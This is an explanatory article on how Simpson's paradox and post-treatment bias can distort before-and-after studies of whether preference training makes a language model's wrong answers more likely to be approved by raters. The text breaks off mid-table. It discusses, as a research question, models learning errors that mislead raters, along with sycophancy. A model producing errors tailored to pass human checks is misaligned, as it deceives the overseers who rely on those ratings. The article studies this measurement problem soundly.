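# Simpson's paradox in rater approval of wrong answers before and after preference training

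## What does it mean for raters to approve more wrong answers after training?

Preference training further trains a language model (a program that writes text by predicting the next word) on people's judgements of its outputs. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who judge the outputs, called raters, make mistakes, so a model trained to score well with them might come to produce errors that they overlook. Researchers test for this by measuring how often raters approve a model's wrong answers before and after the training.

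Raters can approve a larger share of wrong answers after training even if no error has become more persuasive. Training also changes which questions the model gets wrong, and raters may find errors easier to catch on some questions than on others. In the extreme case, known as Simpson's paradox, the overall approval rate for wrong answers rises even though it falls within every group of questions.

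### Preference training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers first train the model on well-written replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. They then show people alternative outputs for the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a second model to those choices. This second model, the reward model, scores how good a piece of text is. In the last step, the language model generates many outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

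The usual reward model turns scores into predicted choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and only their difference matters. If A scores one point higher than B, that corresponds to a 73% chance that the rater picks A. Some methods related to RLHF don't use a reward model. Direct preference optimisation, for instance, trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs. Developers now combine preference training with other stages, such as reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

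The three steps don't require the preferred output to be true. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often better than the alternatives shown but still incorrect, and sometimes every alternative is wrong. A rater shown a sloppy wrong answer and a well-argued wrong answer will probably choose the well-argued one, and training then makes similar answers more likely.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this sort of thing happens. Their subject is a neighbouring failure, a model's agreement with a user's false belief, but the core result covers any trait an answer can have. In an idealised version of RLHF, training reweights the answers that the model could already give:

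new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The number β represents how hard the training pushes towards reward. A trait therefore becomes more common among the answers to a given prompt exactly when exp(β × reward) is higher, on average, for answers with the trait than for answers without it. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

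The same algebra applies to only the wrong answers to a single question, with "a rater would approve this" as the trait. If the reward model scores plausible errors above obvious ones, plausible errors make up a larger share of the wrong answers after training. This gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that training makes errors more convincing. In this sense, the claim is about one question at a time, which affects how it should be measured.

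### The before-and-after study

The basic study compares two versions of one language model, one from before preference training (the before-model) and one from after it (the after-model). Researchers ask both versions the same questions and check their answers against an answer key. For a reading-comprehension question, the key might be the option that several readers chose without a time limit, and for a programming problem, it might be a set of tests that the program must pass.

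Human raters then judge each answer without seeing the key, usually under a time limit. A rater approves an answer by judging it correct, whether or not it matches the key. The raters do not know which model wrote the answer. It also helps if no rater sees the same question twice, because errors could be easier to spot the second time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study with this design.

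Each answer is correct or wrong, and raters approve or reject it, so each model's results fit in a two-by-two table of counts. The two tables below use invented numbers for 200 questions.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before-model, correct | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Before-model, wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| After-model, correct | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| After-model, wrong | 30 | 30 | 60 |

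An approved wrong answer is a false positive, because the rater's verdict is positive but mistaken. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. It is 40 out of 100 for the model before training and 30 out of 60 for the model after training.

People easily confuse this rate with two others that have the same numerator.

| Quantity | Before-model | After-model |
| --- | --- | --- |
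| Approved, among wrong answers (false-positive rate) | 40/100 = 40% | 30/60 = 50% |
| Wrong, among approved answers (false discovery rate) | 40/120 = 33% | 30/150 = 20% |
| Both wrong and approved, among all answers | 40/200 = 20% | 30/200 = 15% |

In this example, the false-positive rate rises from 40% to 50%, while the number of wrong answers approved falls from 40 to 30 and the false discovery rate also falls. Fewer wrong answers are approved because the after-model makes fewer errors, even though each error is more likely to be approved. "Raters approve more wrong answers after training" is therefore true of the rate but false of the count. The false discovery rate, which has improved a lot, matters for deciding whether to rely on an approved answer. To judge how well raters catch errors, the relevant measure is the false-positive rate.

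In *The right word*, a biostatistician's note on Covid-19 testing, Lumley (2020) points out that "false positive rate" can mean false positives as a share of all positive results, of all people without the disease, or of all tests, and that the first two usages are both common. The names in the table above follow Emmert-Streib, Moutari and Dehmer (2019), who in *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making* define the false-positive rate as false positives divided by all truly negative cases, and the false discovery rate as false positives divided by all positive results.

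The gap between the two can be large. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, imagined trials of 1,000 candidate drugs, 900 of which do nothing. At the conventional 5% threshold, 45 of those 900 get a positive result by chance. If 80 of the 100 working drugs also get a positive result, the 45 false positives are 36% of all 125 positives.

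### Why a rising rate looks like more convincing errors

Overall approval would be a poor measure of persuasion. It rises from 60% to 75% in the invented table, but a model that only learned to answer more questions correctly would also rightly earn more approval. Looking only at wrong answers seems to remove this problem, because when the after-model corrects an old mistake, that answer leaves the "wrong" row and approval of it no longer counts.

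The rest of the design rules out other explanations. Both models answered the same questions, and the raters worked under the same conditions and could not favour one model because they did not know which had written each answer. If they still approve a larger share of the trained model's errors, the natural conclusion is that the errors themselves have changed. Wen and colleagues interpreted a rise in the false-positive rate this way, as a sign that RLHF makes wrong outputs more convincing. This would be troubling if it held generally, because developers use human approval both to train models and to check whether they have improved.

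This reasoning has a gap, though, because the two models received the same questions but got different sets of them wrong. Epidemiologists know this problem well, and early Covid-19 data contain an unusually clear example.

### Covid-19 deaths in Italy and China

A disease's case fatality rate is the share of confirmed cases that are fatal. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares this rate in a Chinese report of 17 February 2020 with the rate in an Italian report of 9 March. Italy had recorded 357 deaths among 8,026 confirmed cases (4.4%), nearly twice the rate in China, which had recorded 1,023 deaths among 44,672 confirmed cases (2.3%).

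The breakdown by age gives the opposite impression.

| Age | Italy: share of cases | Italy: fatality rate | China: share of cases | China: fatality rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–9 | 0.5% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 10–19 | 1.1% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 20–29 | 3.7% | 0% | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| 30–39 | 5.9% | 0% | 17.0% | 0.2% |
| 40–49 | 11.1% | 0.1% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| 50–59 | 18.1% | 0.2% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
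| 60–69 | 18.3% | 2.5% | 19.2% | 3.6% |
| 70–79 | 22.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| 80 and over | 19.1% | 13.2% | 3.2% | 14.8% |
| All ages | | 4.4% | | 2.3% |

China's fatality rate was higher than Italy's in every age group except children under ten, among whom neither country had recorded a death. Italy's overall rate was still higher because its patients were much older. About 41% of Italy's confirmed cases were people aged 70 or over, compared with 12% of China's, and in both countries old people were far more likely to die. Von Kügelgen and colleagues calculated that China's overall rate would have been more than three percentage points higher if its patients had the same mix of ages as Italy's and nothing else had changed.

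This is Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it broadly, as an association between two variables that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides the population into subpopulations. The Italian case is the strict form, a full reversal. Karl Pearson described the phenomenon in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, but it is named after Edward Simpson, who published a short paper on it in 1951.

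The reversal lasted only until around the middle of March. As hospitals in northern Italy came under extreme strain, fatality rates within age groups rose so much that Italy's rate became higher than China's even at a fixed mix of ages. Italy's overall rate was higher both before and after that change, so nobody could have worked out from the overall rates alone whether an Italian patient of a given age was doing better or worse than a Chinese one.

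The Covid-19 example is closer to the problem with raters than other textbook examples of the paradox, such as kidney stones and university admissions, because its denominator is confirmed cases. These are the people whom a health system chose to test and who then tested positive, not a sample of everyone with the virus. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that the choice of whom to test depends on the country's testing policy and on the patient's age, partly because older patients tend to have worse symptoms.

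The cruise ship *Diamond Princess* shows how much the selection can matter. Health workers carried out 3,063 tests among its 3,711 passengers and crew and detected 619 cases, about half of them without symptoms. Three quarters of the 619 were aged 60 or over, an older group than Italy's cases, yet only 1.1% died.

Wrong answers are a similarly selected group. A question enters the denominator of a model's false-positive rate only if the model answers it incorrectly, and preference training can change which questions those are. In the comparison with Covid-19, the model corresponds to the country, the question's difficulty to the patient's age, and approval to death. Researchers need evidence to establish whether raters approve errors more readily on hard questions, just as doctors established the effect of age.

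In the invented table, the before-model got 100 questions wrong and the after-model got 60 wrong. Suppose the after-model repeats 60 of the before-model's wrong answers word for word and answers the other 40 questions correctly. Suppose also that the 40 wrong answers it corrected had the more obvious errors, and that raters had approved 10 of them and rejected 30. Raters then approve 30 of the remaining 60 wrong answers and reject 30, as in the table. The false-positive rate rises from 40% to 50% even though no wrong answer has become more convincing.

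Actual training corrects some wrong answers, makes some right answers wrong, and rewrites many answers that stay wrong. The model's wrong answers before and after training therefore come from different sets of questions. The pooled rate, which is the false-positive rate over all of a model's wrong answers regardless of difficulty, combines the effects of all three changes.

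## How can the pooled rate rise while the rate at every difficulty level falls?

The pooled rate is a weighted average of the rates at each difficulty level. It can rise because those rates rose or because the levels with higher rates came to count for more. To tell which happened, researchers need to know how difficult each question is. Suppose they sort the questions by difficulty without reference to either model. Two levels, easy and hard, are enough to show the problem.

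### The pooled rate as a weighted average

Write f(d) for the false-positive rate at level d, and w(d) for the share of the model's wrong answers that fall in that level. The pooled rate F is then:

F = sum over levels of w(d) × f(d)

This identity requires no assumptions. Multiplying the number of wrong answers at a difficulty level by f(d) gives the number that raters approved at that level. Adding up these numbers for all levels and dividing by the total number of wrong answers gives F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the law of total probability to derive the same identity for recovery rates in a medical trial.

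The shares w(d) make up the model's error mix. They depend on the number of questions at each level, n(d), and on the model's error rate at that level, e(d):

w(d) = n(d) × e(d) / (sum over levels of n × e)

Researchers choose n(d) and can keep it the same for both models, but they can't control the error rates e(d) in this way. When training changes those rates, it can also change the weights in the average.

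Training doesn't always change the mix of easy and hard questions among a model's errors. For a fixed set of questions, that mix depends only on the ratio between the two error rates. With equally many easy and hard questions, if training cuts both error rates from 60% to 30%, half the errors are on hard questions both before and after. The mix changes when training removes a larger fraction of the errors at one level than at the other, which can happen even if both error rates fall by the same number of percentage points. If the error rate falls from 20% to 10% on easy questions and from 80% to 70% on hard ones, training has removed half of the easy errors but only an eighth of the hard ones, so the hard share of errors rises from 80% to 87.5%.

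### Example A: every level falls and the pooled rate rises

This example uses an invented test with 500 easy and 500 hard questions. Each cell below shows how many wrong answers raters approved, out of all the wrong answers at that level.

| Example A | Before-model | After-model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 60/300 = 20% | 9/60 = 15% |
| Hard | 180/300 = 60% | 132/240 = 55% |
| All wrong answers | 240/600 = 40% | 141/300 = 47% |

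Raters approve a smaller share of the after-model's errors on both easy and hard questions, but the pooled rate rises by 7 points. It goes from 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 to 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 55 = 47.

Training removed four fifths of the errors on easy questions but only one fifth of those on hard questions, so hard questions' share of the errors rose from half to four fifths. Raters approve wrong answers to hard questions more often than wrong answers to easy ones, whichever model wrote them, so this shift raised the pooled rate even though the rate fell at every difficulty level.

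In this example, the model's accuracy rose from 40% to 70% after training, raters caught a larger share of its errors at both difficulty levels, and the number of wrong answers they approved fell from 240 to 141. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would still conclude that training had made the model's errors more convincing.

Linusson and Stamps (2018), in *Correlation and Simpson Conversion in 2×2×2 Contingency Tables*, describe a standard way to draw this. Each difficulty level is an arrow that runs right by the number of rejected errors and up by the number of approved ones, so a steeper arrow means a higher approval rate. The before-model's easy arrow runs 240 across and 60 up, and its hard arrow runs 120 across and 180 up. Laid end to end, they reach 360 across and 240 up. The after-model's arrows are each flatter than their before-model counterparts, at 51 across and 9 up for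 easy questions and 108 across and 132 up for hard ones. But its easy arrow is also much shorter, so the sum of its arrows has nearly the same direction as the hard arrow and is steeper than the before-model's sum.

### Example B: every level rises and the pooled rate falls

The reverse can also happen. In a second invented test, again with 500 easy and 500 hard questions, training helps mostly with the hard ones.

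| Example B | Before-model | After-model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 20/100 = 20% | 25/100 = 25% |
| Hard | 240/400 = 60% | 65/100 = 65% |
| All wrong answers | 260/500 = 52% | 90/200 = 45% |

In example B, raters now approve a larger share of errors at both difficulty levels, which should worry a developer. The pooled rate still falls by 7 points because the share of errors at the hard level has dropped from 80% to 50%. Example A is a false alarm, but here a study that reported only pooled rates would miss a real problem and count the result as evidence that training had made errors easier to catch.

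Both examples are full reversals, like the Covid-19 fatality rates in Italy and China.

The pooled rate can also change when the rate at every difficulty level stays the same. Suppose raters approve 20% of easy errors and 60% of hard errors both before and after training, but the hard share of the errors rises from 50% to 80%. The pooled rate then rises from 40% to 52%. The whole rise is a mix effect, the part of a change in the pooled rate that comes from a change in the error mix. Statisticians call this case Yule's association paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an association between sleeping in one's clothes and waking up with a headache, which disappears when one compares people who drank equally much the night before. Similarly, the 12-point rise disappears when one compares errors on equally hard questions.

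### How far the mix has to shift

With two levels, a little algebra gives the exact condition for a reversal. Let s be the hard share of the before-model's errors and s′ the hard share of the after-model's. Let g be the gap between the before-model's hard and easy rates, in percentage points. The before-model's pooled rate is its easy rate plus s × g. Now suppose that training lowers both level rates by the same amount, δ. The gap stays the same, so the after-model's pooled rate is the old easy rate, minus δ, plus s′ × g. Subtracting one from the other gives:

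change in pooled rate = (s′ − s) × g − δ

The pooled rate therefore rises exactly when the rise in the hard share, multiplied by the gap between the hard and easy rates, exceeds δ. In example A, the hard share rises by 0.3 and the gap is 40 points, so the shift in mix adds 12 points to the pooled rate. The fall at each level subtracts 5, so the pooled rate rises by 7 points. In example B, the shift in mix subtracts 12 points and the rise at each level adds 5, so the pooled rate falls by 7 points.

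If the two rates fall by different amounts, the same formula holds with δ replaced by the average of the two falls, weighted by the after-model's error mix.

Under this condition, if the gap is 40 points, the hard share has to rise by more than 12.5 points to hide a 5-point fall. If the gap is 10 points, it has to rise by more than 50. A hard share that is 50% before training can rise by at most 50 points, so with a 40-point gap the change in mix can hide a fall of up to 20 points.

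Linusson and Stamps give a real reversal from outside AI that fits the same formula, the US House of Representatives vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In the northern states, 95% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans voted for the bill. In the southern states, 9% of Democrats and none of the 11 Republicans did. Democrats supported the bill at a higher rate in both regions, but overall 80% of Republicans and only 63% of Democrats voted for it, because southerners made up 37% of the voting Democrats and 6% of the voting Republicans.

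*A Bayes view on Simpson's paradox* (Nehmiz, 2016) gives the figures for kidney-stone surgery. Open surgery succeeded for 93% of small stones and 73% of large ones. Percutaneous surgery, which goes through a small puncture in the skin, succeeded for 87% and 69%. Because surgeons had mostly used the percutaneous method on small stones, it had the higher overall success rate, 83% against 78%.

The table below shows all three reversals split by the formula. Each row makes the comparison from the side with higher rates within groups to the side with lower ones.

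| Comparison | Rise in share of the high-rate group | Gap between groups | Contribution of the mix | Average fall within groups | Change in overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example A (invented) | 30 points | 40 points | +12.0 | 5.0 | +7.0 |
| Civil Rights Act, Democrats to Republicans | 31 points | 86 points | +26.7 | 9.6 | +17.1 |
| Kidney stones, open to percutaneous | 52 points | 20 points | +10.5 | 5.9 | +4.6 |

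The vote reversed because of a very large gap between the regions, and the surgery figures reversed because of a very large shift in which patients got which operation. The invented example reverses with a smaller gap than the vote's and a smaller shift than the surgery's. Its 30-point shift and 40-point gap are still large, and whether real models and raters produce anything similar is an empirical question.

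### When a reversal cannot happen

Two conditions each exclude a reversal on their own.

One condition that rules out a reversal is that the two models have the same error mix. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) credits the explanation of the reversal to the statistician Colin Blyth, who pointed out in 1972 that the two overall rates are averages of the group rates with different weights. If both models have the same weights, the change in the pooled rate is a weighted average of the changes in the false-positive rate at each level. So if the rate falls at every level, the pooled rate also falls, by an amount between the smallest and largest of those falls.

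That last guarantee holds for differences in percentage points but not for the odds ratio, which many statistical packages report by default. The odds of approval are the approved errors divided by the rejected ones, and the odds ratio compares the odds after training with the odds before. Suppose half of each model's errors are on hard questions, and approval rises from 20% to 50% on easy questions and from 80% to 94% on hard ones. The odds ratio is about 4 at each level, but the pooled rate rises from 50% to 72%, which gives an odds ratio of 2.6 even though the mix hasn't changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the general result to Good and Mittal (1987). Percentage points are therefore safer for comparing pooled and level rates.

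The other condition is that the two models' ranges of level rates do not overlap. A pooled rate always lies between the lowest and highest level rates it combines. Suppose raters approve 50% of the before-model's easy errors and 60% of its hard ones, compared with 30% and 40% for the after-model. The before-model's pooled rate is then at least 50% and the after-model's is at most 40%, whatever the mix of easy and hard errors in each. In example A the ranges overlap, because the after-model's rate on hard questions (55%) is far above the before-model's rate on easy ones (20%).

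A reversal therefore requires the two ranges of level rates to overlap. Mittal proved in 1991 that whenever they overlap and all the level rates move in the same direction, some choice of error mixes produces a reversal. So researchers who find an overlap can't rule out a reversal from the level rates alone. They also have to look at the mixes.

Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox: A Singularity of Statistical and Inductive Inference*, prove further requirements for tables with two groups. One is that raters must approve each model's easy and hard errors at different rates. If they approved the before-model's easy and hard errors at the same rate, its pooled rate would equal that rate under any mix. If approval then fell at both levels, both of the after-model's rates would be below the before-model's pooled rate, so the after-model's pooled rate would be lower too.

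For the pooled rate to rise while the rate at both levels falls, the model's errors must also shift towards the level where raters approve errors at a higher rate. If errors on hard questions are more difficult for raters to catch, those errors must make up a larger share of all the model's errors after training. A shift towards errors on easy questions would make the pooled rate fall further.

### Why giving both models the same questions does not help

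The before-and-after study gives both models the same questions, which equalises difficulty only over the full set of answers. In example A, half of each model's 1,000 answers are to hard questions.

The researchers fixed the shares of easy and hard questions, so they are the same for both models. This prevents a reversal in any rate whose denominator is all answers. For example, total approval, the share of all answers that raters approve, is an average of the rates at each difficulty level, weighted by those shares. If total approval falls at each level, it also falls overall.

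If the mix of easy and hard questions stays the same, the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved also cannot rise overall when it falls at every difficulty level. In example A it falls from 12% to 1.8% on easy questions and from 36% to 26.4% on hard ones, so it falls from 24% to 14.1% overall. The false-positive rate, however, has only the wrong answers in its denominator, and the mix of easy and hard questions among those can change with training.

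A small causal diagram helps to show why. It has four variables: training (before or after), difficulty, whether the answer is wrong, and whether the rater approves it. The arrows are:

- from training to wrongness, because training changes which questions the model gets wrong;
- from difficulty to wrongness, because models get hard questions wrong more often;
- from difficulty to approval, because raters may miss more errors on hard questions;
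- from training to approval, because training may make errors more or less convincing.

The study is meant to measure the last arrow. Training and difficulty are unrelated over all answers, since both models received the same questions. But both affect whether an answer is wrong, which makes wrongness a collider. Looking only at cases where a collider takes a particular value can create an association between its causes. In example A, 50% of the before-model's errors are on hard questions, compared with 80% of the after-model's. Because difficulty also affects approval, comparing approval of the two models' wrong answers includes the effect of difficulty along with that of training.

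Experimenters call this post-treatment bias, or conditioning on an outcome of the treatment. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain it with an imaginary trial in which researchers randomly assign students to take a civics course or not, and later compare how many vote. The two groups are alike at the start. Suppose the researchers then compare only the students who have little interest in politics after the course. If the course works, it will have raised the interest of the students who were easiest to engage, who in the example tend to come from better-off families. The students who took the course and are still uninterested were therefore harder to engage to begin with than the uninterested students who did not take it. They may also vote less, which makes a successful course look harmful.

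The errors that remain after training are like those students. If training corrects the easiest errors, and those are also the easiest for raters to spot, the remaining errors are unusually hard to spot.

Montgomery and colleagues show that the resulting bias can be positive or negative and of any size. They found that 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 made this mistake by conditioning on something the treatment could have affected. The problem can also arise without deliberate subgroup analysis. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* gives the example of attention checks, which many experimenters use to exclude careless participants. If the treatment affects attention, and some unmeasured trait affects both attention and the outcome, excluding these participants introduces confounding into a randomised experiment.

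#### Friendly replies from election officials

An experiment on discrimination closely resembles the problem with raters. White, Nathan and Faller (2015) emailed US election officials with a question about voting requirements, using either Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, which they could only do for officials who replied.

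Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, objects that the two sets of replies come from different sorts of officials, because some officials would answer anyone while others would answer only senders with one kind of name. Friendliness towards a Latino sender isn't defined for an official who would never reply to one. Coppock says that conditioning on the reply "de-randomizes" the experiment.

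The results depended on which officials were compared. Officials who replied were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be friendly to Latino names, but the gap was not statistically significant. When Coppock kept all officials in the denominator by counting every missing reply as "not friendly", the gap was 6 points and significant. For officials who would have replied to either name, a method that makes few assumptions could only place the effect between −66 and +65 points.

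Test questions fall into four groups: those the model gets wrong both before and after training, only before, only after, and at neither point. The question of whether training made a wrong answer more convincing makes sense only for the first group, because in the others at least one of the two answers is correct.

Researchers who compare models can look up which questions both models got wrong, because both models answer every question. Coppock had no equivalent record, because each official received only one email and nobody could observe how the same official would have responded to an email with the other name.

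#### The same problem in other tests of language models

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests for social bias, which don't involve human raters. A common score on these tests is the share of answered questions on which the model gives the stereotyped answer. Alignment training can change which questions the model answers, so two versions of the model given the same test are in effect scored on different questions. The share of stereotyped answers may then rise because the model keeps giving stereotyped answers it already gave but stops answering many of the other questions.

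Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied the reverse case, in which evaluators look only at *correct* answers. They tested whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer by editing a step in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed as it should. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, GLM-5.3 passed this test 7.4 percentage points more often among problems it had originally answered correctly than among all problems. All four model deployments they examined had a gap in the same direction. Differences in the number of editable operations, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for 43% of the GLM-5.3 gap.

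Pan and Pan also give a formula for the size of such gaps, and it carries over to wrong answers. Let the averages and the covariance below run over all questions on the test, with e as the error rate and f as the false-positive rate for a question's difficulty level:

pooled rate = average of f + covariance(e, f) / average of e

The covariance is positive when the model makes more errors at the levels where raters approve a larger share of them. It is zero when the model's error rate is the same at every level, as with the before-model in example A, so that model's pooled rate of 40% equals the plain average of its level rates, 20% and 60%. The after-model gets 12% of easy questions and 48% of hard ones wrong. The plain average of its level rates is 35%, and the covariance term adds 12 points, which gives the pooled rate of 47%. Comparing the plain averages, 40% and 35%, correctly shows a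 fall. An average that uses the same weights for both models is called a standardised rate.

The covariance term biases the comparison between the two pooled rates only if training changes the term. If it adds 12 points to the pooled rate both before and after training, it cancels out of the difference.

### How often reversals occur

Full reversals are rare in random data. Pavlides and Perlman (2009) simulated tables with two groups, two treatments and two outcomes to estimate how rare. They drew each table's eight proportions at random and checked how often one treatment had the higher rate in both groups but the lower rate in the combined table. Applied to wrong answers, the table would have one cell for each combination of difficulty level, model and rater's verdict.

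The probability of a reversal depends somewhat on how one draws the proportions. If every possible set of eight proportions is equally likely, the probability is exactly 1 in 60, as Nehmiz reports. Pavlides and Perlman estimated it for this distribution and for the Jeffreys distribution, a standard alternative that produces more lopsided tables. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their estimates for both are between 0 and 3%.

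Part of the reason is that half of the equally likely tables can't contain a reversal, because their two groups show opposite trends. Among the other half, the probability of a reversal is 1 in 30, which is still low.

These figures are a useful check on the suspicion that any pooled result might reverse the trend within groups, but they describe tables whose cells are unrelated to each other. A model's errors probably don't fit that description, since difficulty plausibly affects both what the model gets wrong and what the rater misses. According to the encyclopedia, the simulation's practical value depends on whether its sampling assumptions are sensible and on the many ways researchers could divide real data into groups.

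More fundamentally, the rarity of reversals offers little comfort because a mix effect can badly distort the size of a change without reversing its direction. We can see this by keeping example A's shift in the hard share of the errors, from 50% to 80%, and its 40-point gap, while varying the change at the two levels.

| Change in approval at both levels | Change in the pooled rate |
| --- | --- |
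| +10 points | +22 points |
| +1 point | +13 points |
| 0 | +12 points |
| −5 points | +7 points |
| −12 points | 0 |
| −20 points | −8 points |

The pooled change is off by 12 points in every row, but only the row with −5 shows a reversal. For this shift, a reversal requires the level rates to fall by more than 0 but less than 12 points. Outside that range, the pooled change can have the right sign or be zero, but it is still off by 12 points.

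The second row is probably the most troublesome in practice. Errors did become more convincing, so a researcher who reported this would be right about the direction. But the reported rise would be 13 points when the true rise was 1 point, and checking only whether the rate had also risen at each difficulty level would not reveal the exaggeration.

In the row with −12, a substantial improvement does not appear in the pooled rate at all. Likewise, in Simpson's original example, a treatment raised the recovery rate from 57% to 61% among men and from 40% to 44% among women, but the overall recovery rate was 50% with or without it.

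Statisticians use a broader term, the amalgamation paradox, for any case in which the overall association is stronger or weaker than the association in every group. Reversals are a minority of these cases, so the 1-in-60 figure for reversals doesn't show how common amalgamation paradoxes are.

The rates at different difficulty levels can also move in different directions. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay list the 27 combinations in which each of two groups, and the total, go up, go down or stay the same. All 27 can occur, and only two are strict reversals. Suppose training makes easy errors less convincing, so that their approval rate falls from 20% to 15%, and hard errors slightly more convincing, so that theirs rises from 60% to 62%. If half the errors were easy and half were hard both before and after training, the pooled rate would fall by 1.5 points. With the shift in mix from example A, it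 rises by 12.6 points. Theorems about reversals don't apply here, because the two levels move in opposite directions, but the change in error mix still affects both the sign and the size of the result.

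## Do real models and raters meet the conditions?

A mix effect requires both a change in the error mix and a gap between raters' approval rates for easy and hard errors. Researchers have good data on how training changes a model's errors. They know much less about the gap, and most of what they know comes from experiments that used other language models instead of human raters.

### Errors by difficulty in older models

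*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten came from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the BigScience collaboration's open BLOOM family. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered multiple-choice science questions, and transformed information, for example by rearranging a schedule. Each question came in 15 phrasings, and the models gave about 4.2 million answers in total.

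The difficulty scale didn't depend on the models. For most tasks, the researchers picked a feature that tracks how hard people expect a question to be, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then used a survey to convert that feature to the percentage of people expected to fail, from 0 to 100. A three-letter anagram scores 18 on this scale and a seven-letter one scores 50.

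All the models did worse as difficulty rose, but none had a range of easy questions that it answered without errors. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty level.

If a model stops making errors on hard questions but keeps making them on easy ones, hard questions account for a smaller share of its errors. If raters also overlook a larger share of errors on hard questions than on easy ones, the pooled rate tends to fall. This happened in example B, where the pooled rate fell even though errors became more convincing at both levels. A pattern like GPT-4's therefore can't produce the false alarm of example A.

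This is weak evidence about preference training, though, because GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had both gone through RLHF and differed in many other ways. The study did include three matched pairs, which were the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter LLaMA-2 models and their chat versions trained with RLHF. In its six BLOOM pairs, the later model had only extra supervised training on many tasks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues based their conclusion about harder questions on the newest models in all three families, but the contrast between the two GPT models supports it most clearly.

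### When evasive answers become wrong answers

The same study scored answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Early models without instruction training or RLHF gave many avoidant answers, such as refusals or text that didn't address the question. Later models with one or both kinds of training mostly replaced these with plausible wrong answers, and GPT-4 gave almost no avoidant answers.

How this affects the false-positive rate depends on how researchers count avoidant answers. If they count them as wrong, a question that the model used to evade and now answers incorrectly stays in the pool of wrong answers, so the error mix doesn't change. But raters will seldom mark a refusal as correct and will sometimes approve a plausible error, so the approval rate rises within each difficulty level. The rise reflects a real change in what raters see, but it doesn't mean that the model's attempts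 at an answer have become more convincing.

If researchers leave out avoidant answers, the errors that replace them are new to the pool and shift its mix of easy and hard questions towards their own. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that errors became more common with difficulty while avoidance did not. Avoidant answers were therefore spread more evenly than errors, and turning all of them into errors would shift the mix towards easy questions. But a model that stops evading will also get some of those questions right, probably more of the easy ones.

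Either influence can be the stronger one. For example, a model might face 100 easy and 100 hard questions, get 20 easy and 50 hard ones wrong, and evade 40 of each. Hard questions then make up 71% of its errors. If it stops evading and gets 20 of the 40 easy questions and 36 of the 40 hard ones wrong, the hard share falls to 68%. If it gets only 5 of those easy questions wrong, with the same 36 hard ones, the hard share rises to 77%. Replacing evasions with errors can therefore raise or lower the hard share, so researchers have to look at which questions a particular model used to evade.

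### Errors before and after DPO

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a before-and-after comparison. It reports figures for two open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, at four stages: the original pretrained model, the model after supervised training on example replies, the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the final release. Comparing the second and third stages isolates the effect of preference training.

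They drew 200 questions from each of several standard tests. GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic problems, and MATH500 has harder problems from mathematics competitions. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is the harder of the two. The table below gives the error rates, calculated from their accuracy figures, and the harder test's share of each pair's errors if both tests have the same number of questions.

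| Model and subject | Error rate, easier test | Error rate, harder test | Harder test's share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu, mathematics | 34.1% → 17.8% | 69.4% → 54.9% | 67.1% → 75.5% |
| OLMo, mathematics | 38.6% → 25.1% | 77.8% → 68.3% | 66.8% → 73.1% |
| Tulu, knowledge | 39.6% → 36.2% | 66.2% → 60.3% | 62.6% → 62.5% |
| OLMo, knowledge | 50.1% → 43.8% | 74.1% → 72.7% | 59.7% → 62.4% |

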